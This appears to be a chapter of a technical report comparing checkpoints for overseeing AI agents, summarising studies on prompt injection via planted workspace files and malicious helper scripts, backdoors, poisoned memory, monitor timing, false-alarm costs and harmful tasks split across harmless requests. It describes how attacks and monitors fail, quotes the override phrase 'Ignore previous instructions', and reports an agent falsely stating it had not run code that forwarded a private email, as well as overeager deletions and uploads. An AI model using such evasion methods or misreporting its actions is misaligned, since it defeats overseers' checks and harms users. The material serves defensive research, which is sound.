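Code review works as a safety check because the changes in a pull request don't take effect until someone merges them. Most of an agent's other actions have no built-in pause before they take effect. Developers can often add one, though doing so has drawbacks.

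| Action | A way to hold it for review | What remains if the agent acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Work on a separate branch | Usually nothing, because version control keeps the old text |
| Sending an email | Save it as a draft | The recipient may have read it |
| Deleting database records | Hide them now and erase them a week later | Anything newer than the last backup is lost |
| Paying an invoice | Put the payment in a queue | The company has to persuade the recipient to return the money |
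| Requesting a web page | None that lets the agent use the page | The address may have carried private data to the site |

Web requests are a problem for reviewing only finished work, because later steps may depend on the response. An agent can draft an email for later review and keep working, but if it needs a supplier's answer to continue, it must either send the question before review or stop until someone approves it.

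Holding a dangerous action for approval also turns a review at the end of a task into an action check, because the reviewer approves the action before it runs. In the branch cleanup, the agent could have ended the task by giving the user a list of fourteen branches and a command to delete them. The user could then have spotted a colleague's branch before the command ran.

Merging is also less reversible than it looks. Suppose an approved change includes a script that deletes old customer records, and the company's systems run it automatically after the merge. A programmer can restore the previous version of the code in a minute, but that won't bring back the records, because version control never stored them.

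## Which dangers are visible at which point

The script that deletes old customer records was part of the approved change, so a careful reviewer could have stopped it before the merge. Nothing in the user's original request revealed it. A better guard model may detect more dangers in the text it receives, but it would still have missed the script if it had checked only the request.

The table shows whether the information needed to recognize each danger exists at each checkpoint. It assumes that the developer gives the checker everything available at that point.

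| Source of danger | Intake screening | Plan review | Action check | Finished-work review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Yes, if the user states the aim | Yes, if the steps reveal the aim | Partly, because single calls can look ordinary | Yes, but after the harm |
| Overeager action | No | Only if the agent already intends it | Yes, if the user's limits are on record | Yes, in the record of the run |
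| Honest mistake | No | Only if the plan names the target | Partly, depending on earlier tool results | Often, from the result |
| Prompt injection | Only in material sent with the request | Only if the agent has already read it | Yes, if the checker can tell what the call will do | Yes in the record, often not in the result |
| Agent with its own aims, or a sabotaged model | No | Unreliable, because the agent writes the plan | The act, but not the aim | The act, but not the aim |
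| Necessary step left out | No | Yes, if the plan is complete | No | Yes |
| Change in the surroundings after approval | No | No | No | Yes |

### Dangers that start with the user or the agent

A malicious user often states the aim in the request, as the users in AgentHarm do. If the user lies about the aim, the intake screen can check only the lie, but the steps in the plan may contradict it. For example, a "backup tool" has little reason to hide itself from the computer's owner. An action check usually has less evidence than a plan review, especially if the user spreads the harm over many steps that each look innocent. The full record shows all the steps, but only after the agent has taken them.

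An overeager action isn't visible at intake because the agent hasn't decided on it yet. It is often missing from the plan too, since it can be a reaction to something unexpected, like the failed upload that led Claude to try a public site. Checking each action reveals the exact command, but judging it also requires knowing the user's limits, which were mostly unwritten in the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. The record of the run shows both the command and its effects.

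An agent's honest mistakes are usually about facts, such as who owns a branch or a computing job. A plan reviewer can spot such a mistake only if the plan names the branch or job. A check on each action may need an earlier tool result that names the owner. After the run, a failing test or a complaint may reveal the mistake, but it can go unnoticed if the result looks right.

Plan review is weakest against an agent with its own aims, because the agent writes the plan. It can list only steps that a reviewer will approve and add the harmful one later. An action check doesn't rely on the plan, because it examines the harmful call itself, provided the call passes through the check. Even then, the agent's motive stays hidden. Someone reviewing the record may find that the agent weakened a password check but be unable to tell whether it was sabotage or carelessness.

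### Planted instructions in a shared workspace

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in simulated offices. The agents did finance, law and consulting tasks in workspaces with 115 to 328 files, along with email, chat and calendars. The attacker was a coworker who could change shared files. Twelve models each faced 180 attacks.

In two thirds of the attacks, the danger was in a file or message that the agent might never open. The agents read the planted text in 73% of these runs. An intake screen of the user's request could not have found the text, and a plan reviewer might have missed it even if the agent had explored the workspace before planning. In some attacks, a background program waited until the agent had read a harmless document once, then replaced it with a notice that the file was corrupted and needed a repair script.

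In the remaining attacks, the user asked the agent to run a helper script without knowing that the coworker controlled it. The request named the script but didn't include its code. These attacks succeeded far more often than those through planted text, all of which GPT-6 Astra resisted. Depending on the type, the script attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 3% to 27% of Claude Opus 5's. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting and Opus 5 at its maximum.

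Several agents inspected the script, but at the wrong moment. In one run, Opus 5 sent the commands to run and inspect a compiled helper in the same message. By the time it raised the alarm, the helper had downloaded and executed a remote script. Claude Sonnet 5 ran a helper and read its source code fifteen messages later. GPT-6 Astra tried to read a program as text, got an error, and ran the program in its next step. Yang, Bibi and colleagues conclude that an inspection protects the user only if its result can stop the execution.

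A developer can enforce that order from outside the agent by holding the command until a checker has read the file. This works best for readable code. Attacks through Python source code never succeeded more often than the same attacks through compiled files, which an agent must decode to determine what they do. A checker that can't decode a file can't determine what the command will do, even if it can read the exact command.

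The finished work often looked fine even when an attack had succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, although a third of the attacks on it succeeded. Opus 5's work earned full marks in the run where the helper executed the remote script. Sonnet 5's final answer stated that it had not run the code that forwarded a private email, but the mailbox contained the forwarded email. A reviewer who read only that answer would have been reassured. The attacks all build on 15 underlying tasks, and each model faced each attack only once, so small differences between models mean little.

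### Harmless skills and harmful requests

Many agents load "skills", files of reusable instructions for a type of task, such as publishing a web page. In *Skill-Inject* and similar tests, attackers hide malicious text in these files. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies skills with nothing malicious in them. It compares how each of five fairly small models behaves with and without the skills on three benchmarks.

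The skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. On harmful requests, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a phone. After it received a general skill for using appliances, it recognized the danger but still turned the microwave on.

A scan of the skill files would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from combining ordinary instructions with a harmful request. The request was always visible at intake. A developer who measures how often a model refuses harmful requests should therefore repeat the measurement with the skills the model will use in deployment.

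Zhang and colleagues also tracked individual requests. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but never achieved the harmful goal. A reviewer who judged those 24 runs only by their outcome would have missed the unsafe actions.

Checking each tool call before it ran helped a great deal. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which an agent with skills took an unsafe action. The figures match those for one model, Qwen3-30B.

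| Benchmark | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% | 20.0% |

On the household tasks, an unsafe action got through in nearly half of the runs. The checker had the information it needed in the request, the history and the proposed action, but it made the wrong decision.

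### Six defenses against six risks

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared defenses at different stages of the same agent's work. The agent had 15 simulated household tools, such as "put", "pour" and "turn on". Each task combined a harmless chore with a hazard. For example, the agent might have to put a book on a table while an attacker tried to make it microwave a credit card.

They introduced the hazard in six ways:

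- **Hostile request:** the harmful instruction is in the user's prompt.
- **Poisoned memory:** the agent retrieves a false record of an earlier request and its harmful plan.
- **Backdoor:** a trigger word activates a hidden instruction, and the agent writes a harmful plan.
- **Wrong call:** the plan is safe, but the researchers swap the agent's tool call for a dangerous one.
- **Changed surroundings:** the plan and the call are both safe, but something goes wrong in the room as the tool runs.
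- **Planted text:** the harmful instruction is in a tool's result.

The table shows how often the hazard succeeded against each defense used alone, and against all six together.

| Defense and what it checks | Hostile request | Poisoned memory | Backdoor | Wrong call | Changed surroundings | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.8% | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| LC-GuardRail: the request | 39.3% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
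| A-MemGuard: retrieved memory | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| AgentSpec*: the plan | 8.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 51.1% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| AgentSpec: the tool call | 2.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| AIR: the room after the call | 1.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| ParseData: the tool's result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 95.6% | 0% |
| All six together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

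The request guard did not help against hazards that arose later. The plan check stopped most harmful plans, whatever had caused them, but it barely helped when the agent made the wrong call instead of taking a safe step. The tool-call check stopped nearly every hazard that required a tool call. ParseData's 77.8% for wrong calls is weak evidence that it does worse than no defense, because that column covers only 45 tasks, judging by the percentages, and the figure was 51.1% in a repeat with a smaller guard model.

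Every defense except AIR failed when the surroundings changed, because nothing was wrong with the plan or the call. AIR repairs problems after they occur. If water spills onto an appliance, for example, it turns the appliance off and removes the water. Its 0% therefore doesn't mean that nothing bad happened, and this kind of repair can't undo a sent email. Xiao and colleagues also point out that facts can go out of date between a check and the action, as when an agent's plan relies on an account balance that somebody has since spent. Checking again immediately before the action shortens that gap but doesn't eliminate it.

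When a hazard was stopped late, the agent often failed to finish the user's original task. Some attacks told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and it dropped the harmless task. The tool-call check could block the dangerous call but couldn't reliably make the agent return to the original task. With planted text, the agent safely finished 79.3% of tasks under AgentSpec, compared with 100% under ParseData, which removed the text before the agent read it. When AIR dealt with wrong calls, the agent safely finished only 4.4% of tasks.

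These results support a check at the tool call, but less strongly than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues say that the rules for AgentSpec and AIR fit the hazards in their own benchmark. "Never pour water on a toaster" is an easy rule to write, but no equivalent rule identifies a colleague's branch. None of the six risks involves an overeager agent. In the backdoor test, the agent put the harmful step openly in its plan, which an agent trying to hide the step would avoid. Pre-Exec Bench also makes plan review easy by giving the reviewer complete plans.

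The combined system also restored the interrupted chores and finished at least 97.8% of them safely. It averaged 10 to 16 guard calls per task, or 25 to 37 without a filter that skips unnecessary checks. Xiao and colleagues give no timings because these depend heavily on the servers. Without the recovery step, the system still stopped five of the six hazards, but the agent safely finished at most 14.8% of the chores in any column.

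### Rules that no check on past actions can enforce

A check that reads only what has happened so far has limits that a better guard model cannot remove. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out those limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules whose violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone later.

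"Send nothing after reading this file" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file and block any later attempt to send. "Everyone eventually gets access" is not a safety property, because access might still come at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken.

A monitor also can't exactly enforce a rule that a secret must not influence an email, because checking for influence requires comparing the run with another in which the secret was different. Developers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after the agent opens the secret, but this also blocks emails unrelated to the secret.

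*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as an assistant with a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. Suppose the limit is $500 and the agent has already sent a supplier $450 today. If it proposes another $100, the check blocks the transfer because the total would be $550. If it then proposes $50, the check allows it. The check uses only today's total for that recipient and the new amount, without predicting what the agent will do next.

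Now suppose a rule requires the agent to follow every payment with a confirmation to the supplier. The agent hasn't broken the rule when it proposes the payment, so blocking it might stop an agent that was about to send the confirmation. But if the check allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, blocking later actions won't reverse the payment. Ray proves that no check before execution can enforce this rule while leaving every compliant run alone.

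The company could change the process by holding the payment in a queue until the agent has written the confirmation, so the check can verify it before the money leaves. It could also change the rule by adding a one-hour deadline. That would make it clear when the agent has broken the rule, but a check that can only block actions can't make the agent send the confirmation.

Plan review can avoid this limit because a complete plan describes steps that haven't happened yet. For this reason, Schneider's result doesn't cover tools that analyze a whole program before it runs. CaMeLoT, with its rule about unclosed tickets, is one such tool. An action check can at most refuse to let the agent finish while a ticket is open. Plan review keeps its advantage only as long as the agent follows the plan.

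The theory also assumes that the check gets its facts right. Adding up transfers is easy, but another of Ray's rules forbids sending personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Applying that rule requires a judge to decide what counts as personal data, and the judge can make mistakes.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent proposes next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a check on a small agent's actions. With one guard model, 29 attacks succeeded only without the check and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but judging a check solely on recordings of uninterrupted agents could mislead developers.

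### Alarms at the wrong step

A monitor can have all the information it needs and still raise the alarm at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured the timing of alarms with coding agents that begin a task normally and then do something harmful, such as stealing data or installing a backdoor. Its Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes on the first harmful step or within the next three. An earlier alarm gets no credit, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet.

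They tested four detectors on 108 harmful runs and 108 matching harmless ones.

| Detector | Harmful runs flagged (recall) | Harmless runs flagged | Early Intervention Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 types of behavioral rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Text patterns, then a language model for uncertain cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |

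The text patterns flagged 93 of the 108 harmful runs, but only about 21 of those alarms came at the right time. On average, the alarm came five steps before the agent did anything harmful. The patterns did no better than chance on timing, where a detector that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24.

Recall doesn't show this because it counts a harmful run as caught if the detector raises an alarm anywhere in it. A pattern that matches an innocent command in step two therefore counts as catching a theft in step seven. If the alarm stops the run, it prevents the theft by luck, and the same patterns would also stop more than three quarters of the harmless runs. The language model flagged 103 harmful runs, about 92 of them at the right time.

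Felicia and colleagues tested only one set of text patterns, which is too little to support their conclusion that text patterns are unsuitable for monitoring agents as they work. A narrow rule that blocks payments above a limit, for example, can't trigger at the wrong time, because it reacts to the payment itself.

The measure also counts an alarm as early when it comes one step after the harmful action. Each detector reads an action before it runs, so an alarm on a delete command could save the files, but an alarm one step later could not. This matters less for the language model, whose typical alarm came on the harmful step itself. The model was less reliable with subtler harms, scoring 0.72 when agents gave themselves extra permissions and 1.00 for destructive actions, though each category had only about 18 runs.

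Felicia and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3 to generate the synthetic runs from 127 incident patterns, and marked the step at which each agent became harmful. In real work, an agent may drift from its task gradually, and reviewers may disagree about which step was the first harmful one.

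## False alarms, delay and cost at each point

Even a detector with good timing sometimes stops harmless work, and every check takes time and computing, whether or not it finds anything.

### Small error rates over a long task

Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless tool calls, and each goes through a check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of such calls, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode. The expected number of false blocks is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

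A developer who wants false blocks in no more than 2% of such tasks needs an error rate *f* of about 0.01%, or one call in 10,000, from solving 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰⁰ = 0.02. Auto mode's rate of 0.4% is forty times higher, and at that rate the chance of a false block passes 2% on the sixth checked call.

The table repeats the calculation for checks that run less often.

| Check | False positive rate per check | Checks per task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
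|---|---|---|---|
| Intake screening (Anthropic's 2025 chatbot classifiers) | 0.38% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Plan review (Safiron), with two revisions | 7% | 3 | 20% |
| Action check (auto mode) | 0.4% | 200 | 55% |

These rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the products. But Safiron's error rate is about 17 times auto mode's, and it would still disturb fewer tasks because it runs fewer checks per task.

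The cheapest remedy is to check fewer calls. Checking only 14 of the 200 calls would cut the chance of a false block from 55% to about 5%. The reduction may be smaller in practice because developers exempt the calls that are easiest to judge, so the error rate on the rest may be higher.

A check that runs only once can still make several decisions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small language model, withheld at least one required permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Missing even one required permission may prevent the agent from finishing the task.

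### Clustered errors

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Auto mode's classifier rereads the same user messages before every call, so if it misinterprets the request once, it may do so again. An agent also tends to try a similar command after one is blocked.

Clustering leaves the average at 0.8 false blocks per task but concentrates them in fewer tasks. If false blocks always came in groups of four, there would be 0.2 groups per task on average, and about 18% of tasks would have at least one. At the extreme, if the check gave all 200 calls in a task the same verdict, 0.4% of harmless tasks would have any false blocks, but the check would block every call in those tasks.

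However, grouped errors are much worse for the tasks they affect. Three false blocks in a row, enough for Claude Code to return control to the user, would occur in roughly one task in 80,000 if errors were independent, but could occur in nearly one in five if errors came in groups of four. A developer who knows only the error rate per call can't tell which figure is closer, and should count the tasks with at least one false block directly.

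In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) count false alarms by run when they set the threshold for their action check. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score, and they choose the threshold using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a 2% target for disturbed runs, for example, a developer would sort those 99 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 98th. Five alarms in the same run count as one disturbed run, so the method doesn't need to assume that steps are independent.

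This assumes that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On new runs from the benchmark that supplied its threshold, DreamGuard raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs, apparently one run in 27. With the same threshold on three other benchmarks, the rates were 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4%. A company should therefore set the threshold using its own agents' runs.

### When dangerous actions are rare

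Auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. The table applies that recall and the 0.4% false positive rate to a million actions.

| Dangerous actions | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer would have to investigate about 49 flags to find one dangerous action. The developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.008% for half the flags to be correct.

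Benchmarks hide this problem because researchers fill them with harmful examples. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) therefore measure how many harmful runs a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs. They avoid F1 because it changes with the share of harmful runs in the test. A 10% limit would overwhelm a company with thousands of runs a day, but a company can choose its own limit according to how many alarms its staff can investigate.

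Some monitors can't meet any reasonable limit on false alarms. One that Pramod and colleagues tried gave the maximum risk score to about a quarter of harmless runs. Even the strictest threshold would flag those runs, so the false alarm rate could fall below that level only if the monitor raised no alarms at all.

### What happens after a flag

A check may be worth having even if 98% of its flags are wrong, as long as a false flag causes little disruption. If a flag ends the task, the agent may lose an hour of work and leave a job half done. If it pauses the task for a person's decision, the delay depends on whether someone is available to respond. If it returns a reason to the agent, as auto mode does, the agent can usually revise the action and continue.

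Returning a reason also lets the agent attempt a harmful action more than once. If auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Successive attempts would probably resemble each other, which should lower that figure, but the risk is still a good reason to stop a run after repeated blocks.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard reads the task, the history, and the agent's stated plan and proposed call, then answers "proceed", "refuse" or "update". If the answer is "update", the guard explains what went wrong and the agent proposes a new action, which the guard checks again. The agent gets at most three attempts to revise.

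To train the guard, the researchers generated runs in which agents obeyed planted instructions. They labeled these runs "update" because the user's own task was still legitimate, and used "refuse" only for requests that were harmful from the start. They then tested the guard with four agents on 2,040 pairings of an ordinary task with an attacker's instruction, placing the instruction either in the user's request or in a tool result. The table shows averages across the agents and both positions.

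| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Same model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| After training | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

Before training, the guard stopped almost all the attacks, but users got little of their work done because the agents usually refused the whole task. Training more than doubled the share of tasks completed, but it also nearly doubled the number of successful attacks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a successful attack can do. It makes sense for an agent that drafts summaries, but much less sense for one that can make payments.

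The attacks were crude, with wording such as "Ignore previous instructions", and most tasks needed only two tool calls. Sun and colleagues' trained guard still produced many false alarms on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, which resemble its harmful ones. The average refusal rate on these tasks across the four agents rose from 1.6% to 15.6%. An option to revise doesn't help when the guard outputs "refuse" instead.

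One more round of revision was enough to reach a decision after 93.4% of "update" verdicts, and only 2.5% reached the limit. But with one of the agents, the average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took more than 27 seconds.

### A cost formula for each placement

Let *c* be the cost of one check, *f* its false positive rate and *h* the cost of handling one false alarm. Each placement has its own values for all three. The expected cost on a harmless task is then roughly:

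| Placement | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Intake screening | *c* + *f* × *h* |
| Plan review | *v* × (*c* + *f* × *h*), for *v* versions of the plan |
| Action check | *k* × (*c* + *f* × *h*), for *k* checked actions |
| Finished-work review | *c* + *f* × *h* |

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, each check takes 0.6 seconds, and the false positive rate is 0.4%. If each false block leads to a 30-second retry, checks and retries add an expected 200 × (0.6 + 0.004 × 30) = 144 seconds. If the agent instead waits ten minutes for a person after each false block, the expected total is 200 × (0.6 + 0.004 × 600) = 600 seconds. If the first false block ends the task and wastes an hour, there is a 55% chance of losing that hour, so the expected loss is 33 minutes plus the time spent on checks.

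The formula also gives a rough test of whether an action check is worth the delay. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the check catches 83% of them. With 30-second retries, each check adds 0.72 seconds on average, so it saves more time than it takes if the average dangerous action would do more than 0.72 ÷ 0.000083 seconds of damage, or about 2.4 hours. With ten-minute waits, the threshold rises to about ten hours. Deleting a colleague's unsaved work could easily exceed either threshold. The calculation treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of a person's, which overstates how much the delay matters.

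A check also costs money, and the amount depends mainly on how much text the guard reads and writes. Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of a run as the number of tokens read times the price per token read, plus the number written times the price per token written. An action check that rereads the whole history before every call quickly becomes expensive. If a run has 200 steps of 500 tokens each, reading it once at the end takes 100,000 tokens, while rereading everything so far at each step takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million.

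Developers can avoid much of this by having the guard read less of the history, as auto mode's classifier does by leaving out tool results. The provider can also store the processed text and charge less to reuse it. However, asking the guard to reason before it answers can multiply its output by ten or a hundred.

### Two-stage checks

Most of an agent's actions are easy to judge, so a developer can run a cheap check on all of them and a costly one only on those it flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which discarded the obviously empty parts of a picture first. If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the costly one *c*₂, and the cheap check flags a share *s* of actions, the average cost per action is:

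*c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

Auto mode's fast filter flags about 8.5% of ordinary calls for a second, reasoning stage. If that stage costs ten times as much as the filter, the average cost per call is 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 times that of the filter alone, compared with 10 times for reasoning about every call. If the filter takes half a second and the reasoning stage takes five seconds, the average delay is under a second, but about one call in twelve is delayed by five and a half seconds.

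Anthropic further reduces the compute used by the second stage by giving both stages the same text except for the last instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first's processing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends a percentage of cases, fixed in advance, to the more compute-intensive monitor, which then uses that percentage of the compute it would need to check every case.

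Saving computation this way can reduce safety, because the thorough check can't correct a dangerous action that the quick one lets through. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an auditor that reads only the actions matching certain rules and keywords. This cut average tokens per run from 47,800 to 14,600, but the auditor missed ten unsafe runs that a full audit had caught. In five of those runs, the rules had skipped the crucial action, which in two cases was an ordinary-looking click in a browser.

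A poor first stage can also add false alarms. In the StepShield tests, text patterns decided 74.2% of steps and a language model judged the rest. Felicia and colleagues put the model's price at $0.0003 per step, so using text patterns first saves about four and a half of the six cents it would cost to check a 200-step run with the model alone. But the combination caught fewer harmful runs than the model alone and flagged about eight times as many harmless ones, which few companies would accept for so small a saving. The text patterns could raise an alarm without the model's review, whereas auto mode's filter can't block a call by itself.

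### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

A sandbox can serve as the cheap first stage, because actions inside it need no review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed to go outside it, and Auto-review judged them.
- Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7.
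- After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted users 720 times, compared with 3 times with Auto-review. If the interruptions were spread evenly, a 200-action task would have had about 14 with manual approval, while only about one such task in 17 would have had any with Auto-review. These ratios depend heavily on how tightly a company restricts the sandbox.

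The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 7 denials or 713 approvals were correct. OpenAI's "effective approval rate" of 99.93% is the share of the 10,000 actions that Auto-review didn't deny, including the 9,280 it never judged.

To estimate false alarms, OpenAI ran Auto-review on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may overstate the false positive rate, because some of those denials may have been right. OpenAI lists users who approve commands without understanding them as one of the problems with manual approval. Suppose users approved 1,000 requests, 5 of them by mistake, and the reviewer denied 9, including 4 of the mistakes. Only 5 of the 995 harmless requests would have been denied, a rate of 0.5%. The sample also leaves out harmless requests that users refused, which a reviewer might find harder to judge. Nor does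 the 99.1% figure measure how well Auto-review catches harmful requests, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for commercial agents, makes the same distinction. The guard's developers record how often it blocks an action and how often a new policy disagrees with the current one, but only to find cases worth investigating. They measure error rates on examples with known answers or on samples that people have judged independently.

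Independent judging works better for false alarms than for misses. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 59,000 approved actions, on average, to find one miss. Developers therefore measure recall on planted or previously reported dangers, which may not resemble those they have yet to find.

### Measured delays

The next table gives the added delay for several guards in 2026 tests, and what it would come to over 200 checks.

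| Guard | Delay per check | Over 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 seconds | 5 seconds |
| StepGuard | 0.6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues' guard, including revisions | 5.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 seconds | 18–23 minutes |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 seconds | 24–65 minutes |

The researchers used different hardware and tasks. Many of the tasks were short, and a guard that rereads the history could be slower by the two hundredth check of a long one. Zheng and colleagues, who built StepGuard, measured an average of 4.22 checks per task. The checks took 2.53 seconds, or 7% of the total time, and StepGuard wrote about 196 tokens per check.

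DreamGuard is fast because it doesn't reread the run or write an explanation. It keeps a fixed-size summary, updates it after each step, and uses it to predict what the proposed action would lead to. From that prediction, it estimates whether the action is dangerous now and whether the run is heading toward danger. It doesn't seem to be much less accurate as a result. In a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, Lin and colleagues report safe outcomes in 73% of the unsafe cases, compared with 67% for TS-Guard, the guard from ToolSafe. The difference is three cases. Both guards preserved 90% of the harmless work. But DreamGuard can't tell the agent what to change, so it can't support the kind of revision that Sun and colleagues tested.

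Repairing a problem takes longer than detecting it. *ExpGuard* (2026) protects agents that reuse lessons from earlier tasks, because an attacker may have corrupted those lessons. It added 9.69 seconds and 1,598 tokens per task. A language model that rewrote the suspect material took 24.34 seconds and used 4,067 tokens, while a small classifier took 0.69 seconds but stopped fewer attacks.

Average delay also doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. *Persona Guardrail* set a target of 100 milliseconds per check, and at least 90% of checks met it at every load tested. But at 30 requests a second on one chip, the slowest 1% took longer. If 1% of checks are that slow, an agent that makes 200 checked calls in a task should have about two such delays.

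Some guards, like the linear probe in Anthropic's newer chatbot classifiers, are fast because they read the numbers a model computes internally instead of waiting for it to write a verdict. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found that these numbers can contain information missing from the verdict. They compared pairs of runs with identical messages and actions, in which a different tool description made one run unsafe. The verdicts of three guard models did no better than chance, but a simple calculation on the models' internal numbers rated the unsafe run as riskier in up to 94% of pairs.

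Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, reads a complete run in 40 milliseconds. Its F1 score averaged 86.2 across six benchmarks, while the best of the released guards scored 62.3, but TACIT had trained on other examples from the same benchmarks. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, its lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7 against 61.1). TACIT was tested only on finished runs, so we don't know how accurately it would check individual actions.

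The speed advantage also shrinks when the guard model writes a shorter verdict. Qwen3Guard, which writes about 13 tokens per verdict, took 215 milliseconds, while AgentDoG, which writes two, took 53. A developer can therefore get most of the speed from an ordinary guard model by limiting its answer to a word or two, as Anthropic does in auto mode's fast filter.

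## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

In a split task, each request looks harmless and the harm comes from the combination. For example, a departing employee who wants to take the customer list to a competitor could ask an agent to export a table, compress a folder and upload a file in three separate requests. Honest employees do these things every week, so a checker that reads only one of the requests has no good reason to refuse it. A guard model that answers in a word or two can keep pace with an agent, but its speed doesn't help if nothing in the text it reads is harmful.

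A harmful task may be split into steps in one run, separate requests, or jobs given to different agents. The table shows the information available at each checkpoint.

| Where the parts are | Intake screening | Plan review | Action check | Finished-work review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one run | The aim, if the user states it | Every part, if the plan is complete | The steps so far, which it must connect | Every part, but after the harm |
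| Separate requests from one account | One harmless request | One complete, harmless plan | The current run only | One acceptable result |
| Requests from several accounts | One request, with no sign that it belongs with others | One plan, with no sign that it belongs with others | The current run only | Every part, if someone compares accounts |
| Several agents | The user's request, but not how the agent divides it | Every part, if the main agent's plan lists the delegated jobs | One agent's part | Every part, if someone joins the agents' records |

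To catch a split task, the developer usually has to give the checker more of the record.

### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is a monitor that reads the whole conversation so far. Pramod and colleagues tested this on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and on 583 harmless tasks split the same way. A language model played the agent and simulated its tools.

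They also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. An alarm counted as on time if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that achieved the overall goal. The table gives results for four monitors built on the same model, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Alarm on time | Prompt injections caught |
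|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation; whether the tasks add up to harm | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation; whether the agent's latest action is harmful | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

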